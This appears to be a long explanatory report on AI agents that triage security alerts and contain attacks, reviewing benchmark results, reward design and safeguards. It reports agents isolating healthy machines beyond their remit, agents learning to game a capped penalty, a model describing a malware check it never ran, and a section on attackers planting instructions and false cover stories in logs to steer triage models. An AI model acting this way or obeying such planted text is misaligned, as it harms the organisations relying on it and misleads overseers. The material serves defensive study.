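In Canale's design, the model receives each alert with background information, including a person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. Its instructions include a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious. The model replies with a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review), a confidence level, the events it relied on and a short summary. An ordinary program reads this reply, closes the alert if the verdict is benign and the confidence is high enough, and sends all other alerts to an analyst.

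Other agents gather their own evidence. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave a model one alert and a set of search tools. The tools let it look up other alerts by rule, machine or time, follow a user or address through the logs, count alerts, look for unusual combinations and identify machines. The model chose what to search for and when to stop, then dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst.

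An agent that responds to attacks also has tools that change the network. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates an incident in which the model can query logs and open emails and alerts. The model can also isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user's account without anyone's approval.

Such agents can do harm by cutting off a healthy system or by closing a genuine alert, which leaves an intruder in place. Barnes mainly measured the first error, while Canale and Tsegai and colleagues measured the second.

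### Needless containment

Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack. The attacker, a second language model limited to valid moves, sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The defender has 15 steps to investigate and contain the attack.

Barnes tested four models in January 2026, with 40 episodes each. A follow-up, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), added four more models by February. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

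| Model | Episodes with any containment | Average step of first containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of episodes with any containment that included a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 4.1 | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 9.0 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 8.6 | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 10.6 | 45% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (added later) | 100% | 7.8 | 97.5% | 98% |
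| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (added later) | 100% | 9.8 | 92.5% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (added later) | 97.5% | 4.3 | 60% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 (added later) | 52.5% | 10.6 | 45% | 86% |

Barnes calls the fourth column a false-positive rate, but it is the share of episodes in which the agent contained at least one healthy target, even if it also stopped the attack. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. The follow-up describes the episodes in this column as ones the models "should have left alone", which is misleading because every episode needed a response. GPT-5.2 made about 0.43 wrong containments for every correct one, and Sonnet 4.5 made 0.44, so roughly three in ten of each model's containments were wrong.

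Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. Those episodes account for much of the difference in the fourth column that makes Sonnet 4.5 look far more careful than GPT-5.2. When it did act, Sonnet 4.5 made a mistake nearly as often as GPT-5.2 did.

Barnes reports that every model identified the true threat when it acted, and concludes that the models lack restraint rather than the ability to detect attacks. GPT-5.2's mistakes followed a pattern in which it repeatedly isolated the machine that typically served as the attacker's second foothold and blocked harmless billing and personnel sites. Barnes suggests that the models learned these habits from written security procedures. The models' instructions may also have contributed, because they listed every containment tool with an example of its use.

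Checking a target first did not reliably prevent these errors. Barnes measured the share of containments in which the agent had first looked at trusted evidence about the target. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share, at 72%, yet it contained something healthy in 37 of 40 episodes. Any log query that mentions the target counts as looking at evidence, whatever the log shows, so an agent can score well and still misread what it finds.

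OpenSec's overall score also hides the problem. The agent gains 1 point for a correct containment and loses 0.5 for a wrong one, so containment raises the expected score when the probability that the target is malicious is above 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one third. But *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) reports a 1-point cap on the total deduction for each type of action. After two wrong isolations, the agent loses only the 0.1 points deducted for every step if it makes another, so isolating any machine with more than a 10% chance of being compromised raises the expected score.

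An agent loses no points for missing a containment, but it doesn't earn the point for a correct one. GPT-5.2 scored 3.07 overall and Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.37, even though GPT-5.2 made wrong containments in 33 episodes and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 18. Barnes left out a penalty for missed attacks because it might reward agents that contain everything. Removing the cap would address that risk more directly. Barnes also warns against using the total score to decide whether to deploy a model.

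If the 40 episodes per model are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for these percentages are about 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2. But Barnes lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty used, so some episodes may repeat a scenario, which would widen the intervals. All eight models are older than Gemini 4, which Canale tested in November.

### Wrongful closure

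Canale had two Google models triage the alerts from one of the fusion methods in the simulated company. The scored period contained 73 attacks, 39 of which had triggered at least one alert.

| Triage | False positives left per day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
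| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without search tools, the models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also closed every alert about 31% to 44% of the detected attacks, which removed those attacks from the queue. Analysts would have noticed only that the share of real attacks among their alerts rose from 57% to 88%.

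Every event the models cited was in the material they had received. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts when Canale ran it again, so a second run would not have corrected any of its errors. Small models that Canale later tuned for this task took 99% of their citations on attack alerts from the attack's own events, but still closed 16% to 27% of those alerts because they misjudged the events they had found.

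When Canale removed background information about staff and devices, the share of all attacks that still had an open alert after Flash-Lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%. Search tools raised the share to 47%, but also raised false positives from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

Attacks caused more than half of the alerts in this simulation, which is far from typical. Tsegai and colleagues used a more realistic mix of 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones, taken from recorded logs of a four-day attack on a test network. They tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with five common ways of organising its reasoning. The model dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts with the best method and 70.2% with the worst.

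In the best and simplest method, the model ran up to three searches and then answered. Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Most of the reversals in the first method came without new evidence, so the model was only reinterpreting what it already had.

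The model wrongly closed many attack alerts after its searches found nothing. With ReAct, a method in which each result guides the next search, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result is often uninformative, because the model may have searched the wrong time window or name. Empty searches may not explain the whole difference, since some attacks may leave few related records and be harder to recognise anyway.

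Tsegai and colleagues built an agent, AIDA, that requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. One model investigates the alert and reaches a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning. A third makes the final decision, and may close the alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was sufficiently complete. Attacks made up 18% of all alerts. AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other methods, and dismissed 3.1% of attack alerts.

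Most of the gain in detection probably came from the investigating model's instructions, which tell it to record an empty search as a gap in the evidence, rather than from the debate between models. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating model alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. The two reviewing models cut false alarms from five to one but did not increase the number of attacks caught.

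The test was also easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating every agent in the study. The researchers had also refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording from the same collection, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, an encouraging result from a small sample.

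The choice of model matters as much as the procedure. With AIDA's instructions, the open model Qwen3.5 9B caught 93% of attack alerts in the subset, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B caught 9%.

### Training a model to triage

An organisation can also train a model on its own past alerts. Canale did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model first learned to reproduce correct verdicts through supervised training. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote eight answers to each alert, and the algorithm raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

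| Verdict | Points if the alert is an attack | Points if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Let p be the probability that the alert is an attack. Leaving aside smaller rewards for citing the right events, the expected scores are

benign: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

needs review: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

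malicious: (1 − p) × (−0.5) + p × 1 = 1.5p − 0.5

Closing an alert scores higher than asking for a review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which gives the earlier limit of p < 0.4. Asking for a review scores higher than giving a malicious verdict only when p < 0.5. A model that maximised this reward would therefore ask for a review only when p was between 0.4 and 0.5, and would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

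Canale left ten attack types out of the training to see how well it carried over to unseen attacks. The test included 170 alerts about familiar attack types, 83 about unseen types and 159 false positives.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |
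| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |

All six reinforcement learning runs made the model close more alerts, both real ones and false positives. A second round of supervised training greatly reduced closures of real alerts without changing the share of false positives closed.

The reward is a plausible explanation. The model's estimate of p is probably lower for an unfamiliar attack, and so more likely to fall below 0.4. Canale tested this hypothesis by raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, which lowers the break-even probability from 0.4 to about 0.15. Wrongful closures of unseen types fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another.

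The training algorithm may have weakened the effect of the larger penalty. It scores answers in groups of eight, subtracting the group's average from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the model requests review in seven answers to an attack alert and closes the alert in the eighth, the eighth scores about 2.5 standard deviations below the average whether the penalty is 1 or 5. This is because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation and the eighth answer's distance from the average by the same proportion. The penalty's size affects training only when the group contains at least three different scores.

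The evidence on unseen attacks is also narrow, because 56 of the 83 alerts involved one type, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency. When Canale included every attack type in training, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect and reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% in the single run. A team that tested only on attack types used in training could therefore see an improvement and miss a serious weakness.

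Barnes tried reinforcement learning on the same small model with OpenSec's reward. The trained agent made at least one containment in 75% of episodes, a wrong one in 70% and a correct one in 47.5%. Barnes suggests that it learned to accept the capped deductions and collect the points for correct actions. Barnes compared the agent with Sonnet 4.5 rather than with the same model before training, so it's unclear how much of this behaviour the training caused.

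### Stated confidence

Many designs use the model's own confidence to decide when an alert can be closed without human review. This failed with the models that Canale tuned, because they output a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. A cut-off of 0.7 or 0.9 would close every alert the models judged benign, and a higher one would close none, so no cut-off could separate correct verdicts from mistaken ones. The models learned this value from their supervised training, where every example gave the confidence as 0.9.

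Commercial models vary their stated confidence, but it is not very informative. Flash-Lite's Brier score, given earlier, was no better than it would have been if the model had stated 50% every time, and Gemini 4's was only somewhat better. Canale proposes replacing the number the model writes with the probability it assigns internally to its verdict, calibrated on alerts held back from training. Nobody has tested this in Canale's system.

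A second model's objections may not help with the hardest cases either. AIDA's challenger rates the strength of its objection to each verdict from 0 to 1. It gave at least 0.8 to the 31 verdicts that the deciding model overturned, all of them false alarms, and at most 0.2 to the rest, including the 19 that were wrong. Sending strongly disputed verdicts to an analyst would therefore have caught none of the system's remaining errors.

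### False explanations written by attackers

An intruder can write some of the text that a triage model reads, such as a program's name, the command that starts it or the reason given for requesting access. Canale first planted direct commands in these fields, telling the model to close the alert or disregard its instructions. The planted commands had almost no effect. Flash-Lite closed the alert for one attack because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

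Plausible explanations worked better. Canale had another language model write text for each attack that made the activity look like ordinary, approved work. This model received only the verdict and could try again. Flash-Lite had already closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. Of the other 27, it closed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 had already closed 4 of 28 attacks. It closed 17% of the rest after the first attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that share.

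Barnes found a similar pattern, although the planted text in OpenSec pushed the agent to take wrong actions instead of wrongly closing alerts. An attack counted as successful if the agent called a tool with a name or address that appeared only in the planted text. Crude commands succeeded in 0% to 7.5% of episodes, depending on the model. Text that imitated genuine security notices or log entries succeeded in 15% to 45%, with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the most vulnerable. More elaborate attacks, which used several steps or languages, succeeded in at most 15%.

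Part of the difference in Canale's results may come from tailoring, since the commands were fixed and the explanations were written for each attack. But two separate test systems showed a difference in the same direction, and there is a clear reason for it. Developers can tell a model to treat log fields as data and never as instructions, but this doesn't stop a false explanation, which contains no instructions and which the model uses as evidence.

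An intruder can claim to be doing approved maintenance as easily as an engineer can, so the claim alone should barely change the agent's estimate of the odds of an attack. A matching entry in a maintenance record that the intruder can't edit would be much stronger evidence that the work is legitimate.

In Canale's experiment, the model called the activity malicious in more than 80% of the attacker's attempts, so an intruder who keeps trying may draw attention.

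### Comparing predicted alerts with real ones

An agent can also look for mistakes in its own theory of an attack by predicting what should happen next. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built such an agent from a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics processor. They first trained it on 50,000 examples from past incidents. It tracks six goals: contain the attack, assess its scope, preserve evidence, remove the attacker, strengthen the system and restore service. It then repeats a cycle:

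1. Estimate which goals it has met, and guess the attacker's tactics from the logs.
2. Propose three possible actions.
3. For each action, predict the next alerts and simulate three complete recoveries.
4. Carry out the action with the shortest average recovery.
5. Compare the alerts that follow with the predicted ones. If they differ significantly, ask a larger model, GPT-5.2, to choose a better explanation from a list of candidate tactics.

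Suppose the agent believes an intruder is only stealing files and therefore blocks outgoing traffic. If alerts about encrypted disks follow, its theory was wrong or incomplete, and it should change its plan before spending time on the wrong repairs. An agent that makes no predictions can more easily fit each new alert into its first explanation.

On four collections of recorded incidents, the agent recovered up to 23% faster than three general models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the training and the simulated recoveries mattered most. Revising the theory helped only modestly, perhaps because most incidents needed only about five actions, which left little time for a wrong theory to do damage.

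The comparison works poorly when false alarms are common. The researchers scored the predicted alerts with F1, which combines precision with the share of actual alerts predicted and has a maximum of 1. The agent scored 0.74 to 0.88 on the four most frequent combinations of attack tactics but only 0.57 on normal activity, because false alarms followed no pattern it could learn. A mismatch between predicted and actual alerts may therefore mean that the agent's theory is wrong or that a detector has misfired. An agent that revises its theory after every mismatch could abandon a correct one because of a false alarm.

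The agent's progress record has a similar weakness, because the instructions allow a goal to change from unmet to met but never back. If the agent wrongly concludes that it has contained the attack, later alerts cannot reverse that entry.

The 23% also comes from a scoring rule, not from recovery times measured in minutes. Each action counted as one unit of time, GPT-5.2 added a unit for each action it judged superfluous, and a failed recovery counted as 20. The test used recorded incidents, which can't react to what the agent does, so it could not show whether the agent's actions would have stopped the attacker. The agent took 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan, and an intruder may reach many more machines in that time. The simulated recoveries accounted for most of the computation.

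### What accuracy figures measure

Companies that sell triage agents often advertise a single accuracy figure. In February 2025 the security company CrowdStrike announced that its Charlotte AI triage tool was more than 98% accurate, meaning that it agreed with the company's own analysts more than 98% of the time. Such a figure counts agreement with the analysts' mistakes as accuracy, and it depends heavily on the share of alerts that are real attacks. If 1% of alerts are attacks and the analysts classify every alert correctly, a program that closes every alert agrees with them 99% of the time.

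In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms across 794 test cases built from 129 incident patterns. The paper puts human analysts' rejection rate for false alarms at 70% to 80%.

The next table applies the error rates from several studies to the same imaginary queue of 1,000 alerts, ten of them real. The studies used different alerts, so the table can't be used to rank the agents.

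| Agent | Real alerts passed to analysts | False alerts passed to analysts | Overall accuracy | Share of closed alerts that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 4 in Canale's test | 6.4 | 100 | 90% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with the best of the five methods | 6.0 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| AIDA | 9.7 | 12 | 98.8% | 99.97% |
| The agent in *SIR-Bench* | 9.7 | 263 | 74% | 99.96% |

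The agent with the highest overall accuracy closes four of every ten real alerts. AIDA closes about one in 32, yet its accuracy is slightly lower than that of a program that closes everything. The share of closed alerts that are harmless is at least 99% in every row, so it doesn't show whether an agent misses many attacks either. Anyone comparing these products needs to know the share of real attacks that each agent closed and the number of attacks in the test.

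A test also measures only the part of the job it includes. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on 135 alerts and 25 longer investigations. Tsegai and colleagues point out that each alert came with a selected recording of the relevant network traffic. The model had to interpret the evidence but didn't have to find it, so the test could not reveal the errors that followed empty searches. The longer investigations came from public training exercises with published solutions, so the researchers reworded them and removed names to make it harder for a model to answer from memory.

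The security company Elastic tests models by staging an intrusion on a live copy of its own product and recording every tool each model calls. It records the calls because a model can describe a malware lookup it never performed and then declare a malicious file clean. Scoring only the final verdict would not show that the model had skipped the check.

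## Limiting the damage of a wrong response

Any agent will sometimes isolate a healthy machine or close an alert about a real attack. The harm from a wrong action is roughly

harm = n × (c × t + k)

where n is the number of systems the action affects, c is what each of them loses per hour, t is the number of hours until the action is reversed, and k is any permanent loss per system, such as a deleted file. Most of the safeguards below put a ceiling on one of these quantities. An ordinary program can enforce the ceiling without knowing whether the alert is real, so it still works when the detector and the agent are both wrong.

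### Which actions an agent may take alone

Blast radius depends on n and c, and reversibility depends on t and k. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". The table applies this advice to common responses, though each organisation would have to adjust it to its own systems.

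| Action | Harm if the alert is false | How to reverse it | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a machine's memory | Takes up storage and slows the machine briefly | Nothing to reverse | Agent alone |
| Quarantine one downloaded file | One person loses a file | Restore the stored copy | Agent alone |
| Isolate one laptop for an hour | One person can't work online | Ends by itself | Agent alone, within an hourly limit |
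| Disable an ordinary account | One person loses access to every system | Enable it again | Agent, if an independent detector agrees |
| Block an outside address | May cut off a partner or a shared service | Remove the block | Agent, if an independent detector agrees |
| Close an alert | None, but if the attack is real the intruder stays | Reopen it, if anyone looks | Agent, for low-risk alerts only, with random rechecks |
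| Isolate a payment server | All customers lose the service | Reconnect it, but lost sales stay lost | Person |
| Erase and reinstall a machine | Data and evidence disappear | Restore what a backup contains | Person, after copying the disk |
| Remove a Windows file or root certificate from every machine | The whole organisation may stop working | Perhaps only by hand | Person, then in stages |

The same command may isolate a laptop or a payment server, so permission to run it has to depend on the target as well as the action. The table omits the alert's severity because severity describes the suspected attack, not the harm that the response could do. For example, Defender removed DigiCert's certificates because it classed them as severe malware.

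### Expiry, rollback and protected systems

Automatic expiry limits t. For example, the agent can isolate a laptop for an hour, after which the laptop reconnects unless someone extends the isolation. Similarly, an engineer changing the configuration of a Juniper router can have it restore the old settings unless they confirm the new ones within ten minutes, which helps if the change has cut off the engineer's own connection. The timer must run on the affected machine, because a central server may no longer be able to reach that machine.

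Expiry also reconnects machines that are infected. Suppose an agent isolates 16 machines a day, two of them healthy, and staff normally take eight hours to notice a mistake. The two healthy machines lose a total of 16 hours. A one-hour expiry cuts that to two hours, but someone has to confirm the other 14 isolations within the hour. A lack of new alerts from an isolated machine is no reason to reconnect it early.

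Rollback restores the earlier state, so the agent has to save that state before it acts. A useful test is to run the response on a spare machine and then reverse it over whatever connection remains. This would have exposed McAfee's problem in 2010, when the repair tool could not reach machines that the scanner had knocked offline. The test should cover each configuration in use, because a rollback that works on one version of Windows may fail on another.

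Rollback can also do damage. For example, restoring yesterday's backup erases any work done since. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends that a human approve system restores and data rollbacks.

A protected-asset list names the things an agent may never act on without a person's approval. Sensible entries include operating-system files, root certificates, login and update servers, backups, and the accounts staff would use to repair a mistake. Antipov (2026) argues in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that safe automation needs a record of what each device does, who is responsible for it and what would happen if it stopped. Many organisations have no such record, so their lists will have gaps.

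An intruder on a protected machine would face no automatic response. An alert about such a machine should therefore call a person immediately.

### Rate limits and staged rollout

A rate limit caps how large n can grow before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose a faulty signature wrongly flags 10,000 machines and staff discover the error after two hours. An agent with no limit could isolate all 10,000, whereas one limited to 50 isolations an hour would isolate 100. Technicians would need one day instead of 100 to repair them at the earlier rate of 100 machines a day.

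The same limit slows the response to a real worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. If I machines are infected and the infection grows at a rate of g per hour, about g × I machines catch it each hour. An agent that isolates r infected machines an hour can shrink the outbreak only if

I < r / g

For a worm that doubles every half hour, g is about 1.39.

| Isolations allowed per hour | Healthy machines isolated in two hours after a faulty signature | Largest outbreak the agent can shrink |
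|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 7 machines |
| 50 | 100 | 36 machines |
| 500 | 1,000 | 360 machines |
| No limit | Up to 10,000 | Any size, if the agent is fast enough |

An agent limited to isolating 50 machines an hour would isolate every infected machine in about 35 minutes if it started when 20 were infected. If it started at 100, about 1,060 machines would still be infected and connected two hours later, compared with 1,600 if nobody responded.

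An agent that reaches its limit should therefore call someone who can raise the limit. That person can examine a few of the flagged machines, which is often enough to tell a worm from a faulty signature. In the meantime, the agent could take milder steps, such as blocking the type of traffic the worm uses to spread. An attacker could also use up the limit by provoking 50 false alarms, so the agent should isolate the most likely infections first rather than handling alerts in the order they arrive.

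A staged rollout applies a change to a few machines first and extends it to more if no problems appear after a wait. Suppose a new blocking rule covers 10 machines at first, 100 after half an hour, 1,000 after an hour and all 10,000 after an hour and a half. A fault that staff notice within 20 minutes affects at most 10 machines, and one they notice after 45 minutes affects at most 100. The first group has to include every common configuration. If a fault affects only one machine in 100, a random choice of ten machines will include no affected machine about 90% of the time.

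In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty detection file and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for such files. Staging suits new signatures and long-term blocks better than urgent containment, where waiting between stages gives the attacker more time.

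### Automatic containment in a simulation

Canale simulated what happens when a language model's verdicts trigger containment, comparing three policies on the 73 attacks from the triage experiment. In the first, a person reviewed every alert after a delay that depended on working hours. In the second, a "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 isolated the target immediately, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and everything else went to a person. The third raised the confidence needed for isolation to 0.95.

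| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day | Automatic actions a day | Wrong actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews every alert | 32 of 73 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None | None |
| Automatic at 0.8 | 17 of 73 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic at 0.95 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 14 | 1.3 |

One median covers 32 attacks and the other covers 17, which may have been the easiest to recognise. The medians therefore don't show that automation contained the same attacks 20 minutes sooner. To compare speeds fairly, Canale would have to time both policies on the attacks that both contained.

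Over the day and a half that Canale scored, automation saved 105 reviews, or 70 a day, but contained 15 fewer attacks. Few security teams would refuse to do seven more reviews to contain one more attack. On a real network, where attacks are much rarer, containing each extra attack would take far more reviews. Canale also describes a delay for the human reviewer but no error rate, so the figure of 32 may be too high.

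The stricter policy was still wrong in about two of its 21 actions, or about 9%. A well-calibrated model would be wrong in at most 5% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.95 or more, but 21 actions are too few to establish the policy's true error rate. One of the errors Canale describes isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident.

The automatic policies let the model both isolate targets and close alerts. Canale attributes some of the lost attacks to closures. A team could let the model isolate targets but have a person read every alert it calls benign. Staff would still have roughly 60 alerts a day to review, but the model could no longer remove an attack from the queue.

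### Fixed limits on what a model may close

Canale's recommended system restricts which alerts the model can close, using rules that apply regardless of its answer. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model receives only the remaining alerts, and it can close one only with a "benign" verdict and a confidence of at least 0.9.

| | First three simulated worlds | Three fresh worlds |
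|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 127 | 128 |
| Attacks that reached analysts whatever the model answered | 102 | 105 |
| Attacks that depended on the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
| Attacks left with no open alert after Gemini 4's verdicts | 0 | 4 |
| False positives a day | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without erasing any attack. Erasing none of 25 attacks was weak evidence of perfect safety, because a system that erases 11% of attacks would still produce that result about one time in 20. The fresh worlds are the better test because Canale generated them after finalizing the design.

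The limit on the worst case is a firmer result. A model that confidently closed every alert it saw could erase only 25 of the 127 detected attacks, or 20%. One of Canale's small tuned models erased 15 because it output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer and so always passed the confidence check.

Gemini 4 judged individual alerts less reliably than the zero implies. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The detection method had spread the evidence across several people and machines, each of which could raise its own alert. A team that merged all the alerts about an attack into one case, as Canale suggests for real networks, might lose this protection if the model could close the whole case.

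Duplicate alerts also helped against an attacker who wrote false explanations into the logs. The attacker tried this in seven attacks and got Gemini 4 to close an alert in two of them, but another alert remained each time. These rules don't help when an attack raises no alert. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

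### A closed list of actions

A language model that can write its own commands could make a mistake that no table of permitted actions covers. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer that prevents this by restricting the model to a closed list of actions: block an address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the central system has prepared. The model supplies the target, such as an address or file name. Three of the four authors work for Clone Systems, a security company.

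Before anything runs, ordinary software makes three checks:

1. The action must be on the list.
2. The target must have the right format, such as a valid internet address.
3. The finished command, which the software builds from a template, must use an approved program and contain no characters that could smuggle in a second command.

The system records every command with the model's reasons and the result. It also limits the number of actions in each cycle and enforces a pause before the same rule can act on the same target again.

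A permitted action on the wrong target passes all three checks, because a payment server's address is as valid as an attacker's. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of action and target can still be manipulated. A list of protected assets would block some of these mistakes, but it would not prevent the isolation of a healthy machine that isn't on it. The permitted actions also include deleting a file, which may be permanent, so they still need different levels of approval.

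A separate filter screens the logs for planted instructions before the model reads them. In a test with 200 hostile inputs, the filter caught 94.5%, while the model alone recognised 25%. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Most of the hostile inputs came from public collections of prompts that try to make models misbehave, so the test provides little evidence of how well the filter would catch the plausible cover stories that worked best against Canale's models.

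The filter raised the median response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds, and the researchers recommend running the system with a delay or human approval. The model never analyses a log that the filter blocks, so unless blocked logs go to a person, an attacker could avoid analysis by planting an obvious instruction in the log.

### How well human approval works

The most common safeguard is to have a person approve each action, but people make mistakes too, partly because of fatigue. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and two are mistaken, someone who approves them all without reading is right 98% of the time and gets little warning that the habit is bad. The Australian Signals Directorate lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI for security.

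People also defer to automated verdicts. Antipov's article reports that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it. The claim probably comes from a trial reported in Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent tested.

The trial gave 167 security analysts 25 reported emails each and asked them to identify the malicious ones. One group worked without AI, and another saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some of its verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

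| Agent's verdict | Analysts' error rate with the verdict | Analysts' error rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The threefold claim comes from the last row, though the ratio there is closer to 2.7. The differences in the two "malicious" rows could easily be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts don't simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts. But analysts still agreed with more than half of the wrong ones, because those emails also misled people who had no AI. Requiring a person's approval would therefore have let through about half of the mistaken responses to such emails.

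Combining these error rates with the costs from the earlier laptop and payment-server example gives an estimate of when approval is useful. Suppose the probability of an attack is 0.89 and the reviewer answers instantly. Isolating the laptop without asking has an expected cost of 1.1 units. Requiring approval raises that to 11.3, because the reviewer rejects 12% of the correct isolations and leaves those intruders connected. For the payment server, approval lowers the expected cost from 110 units to 86, because preventing even half of the needless outages saves more than the wrongly rejected isolations cost.

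Asking a reviewer before containing the server has no benefit if the wait adds more than about 30 units of damage in a real attack. Someone reviewing containment requests may make different errors from someone sorting emails, but the result supports asking about the server and not about the laptop.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence from a working security centre where an AI assistant drafted verdicts for analysts. The assistant and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. Each time, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. This shows that people do overrule a machine, but it includes no case in which an analyst rejected a "benign" draft, which is where Bono found the most deference.

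The design of the approval screen can help people catch wrong responses. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's wrong recommendations when they had to make their own decision first. It also notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make the answer easy to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting an action should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

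The remaining difficulty is delay, since a worm that doubles every half hour will double while a request waits 30 minutes for approval. People can review easily reversible actions afterwards instead. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) tested this on a simulated network, where an AI agent isolated machines and blocked addresses under supervision. The average response time fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes, and analysts reversed unintended blocks. An organisation also has to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers a request. It could reasonably let a temporary isolation go ahead, but it should not let a machine be erased without approval.

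### Official guidance

Government advice on automated response predates the current generation of AI agents. In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms, which run playbooks automatically. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, released the same advice as *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*.

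The guidance warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack, isolate the system and disrupt services. It says SOAR is usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team and an established system for collecting and analysing logs, and that getting detection right generally comes first. It also says automation has a benefit, because a playbook can match the speed of attackers who automate their own work, but stresses that these platforms don't replace human responders.

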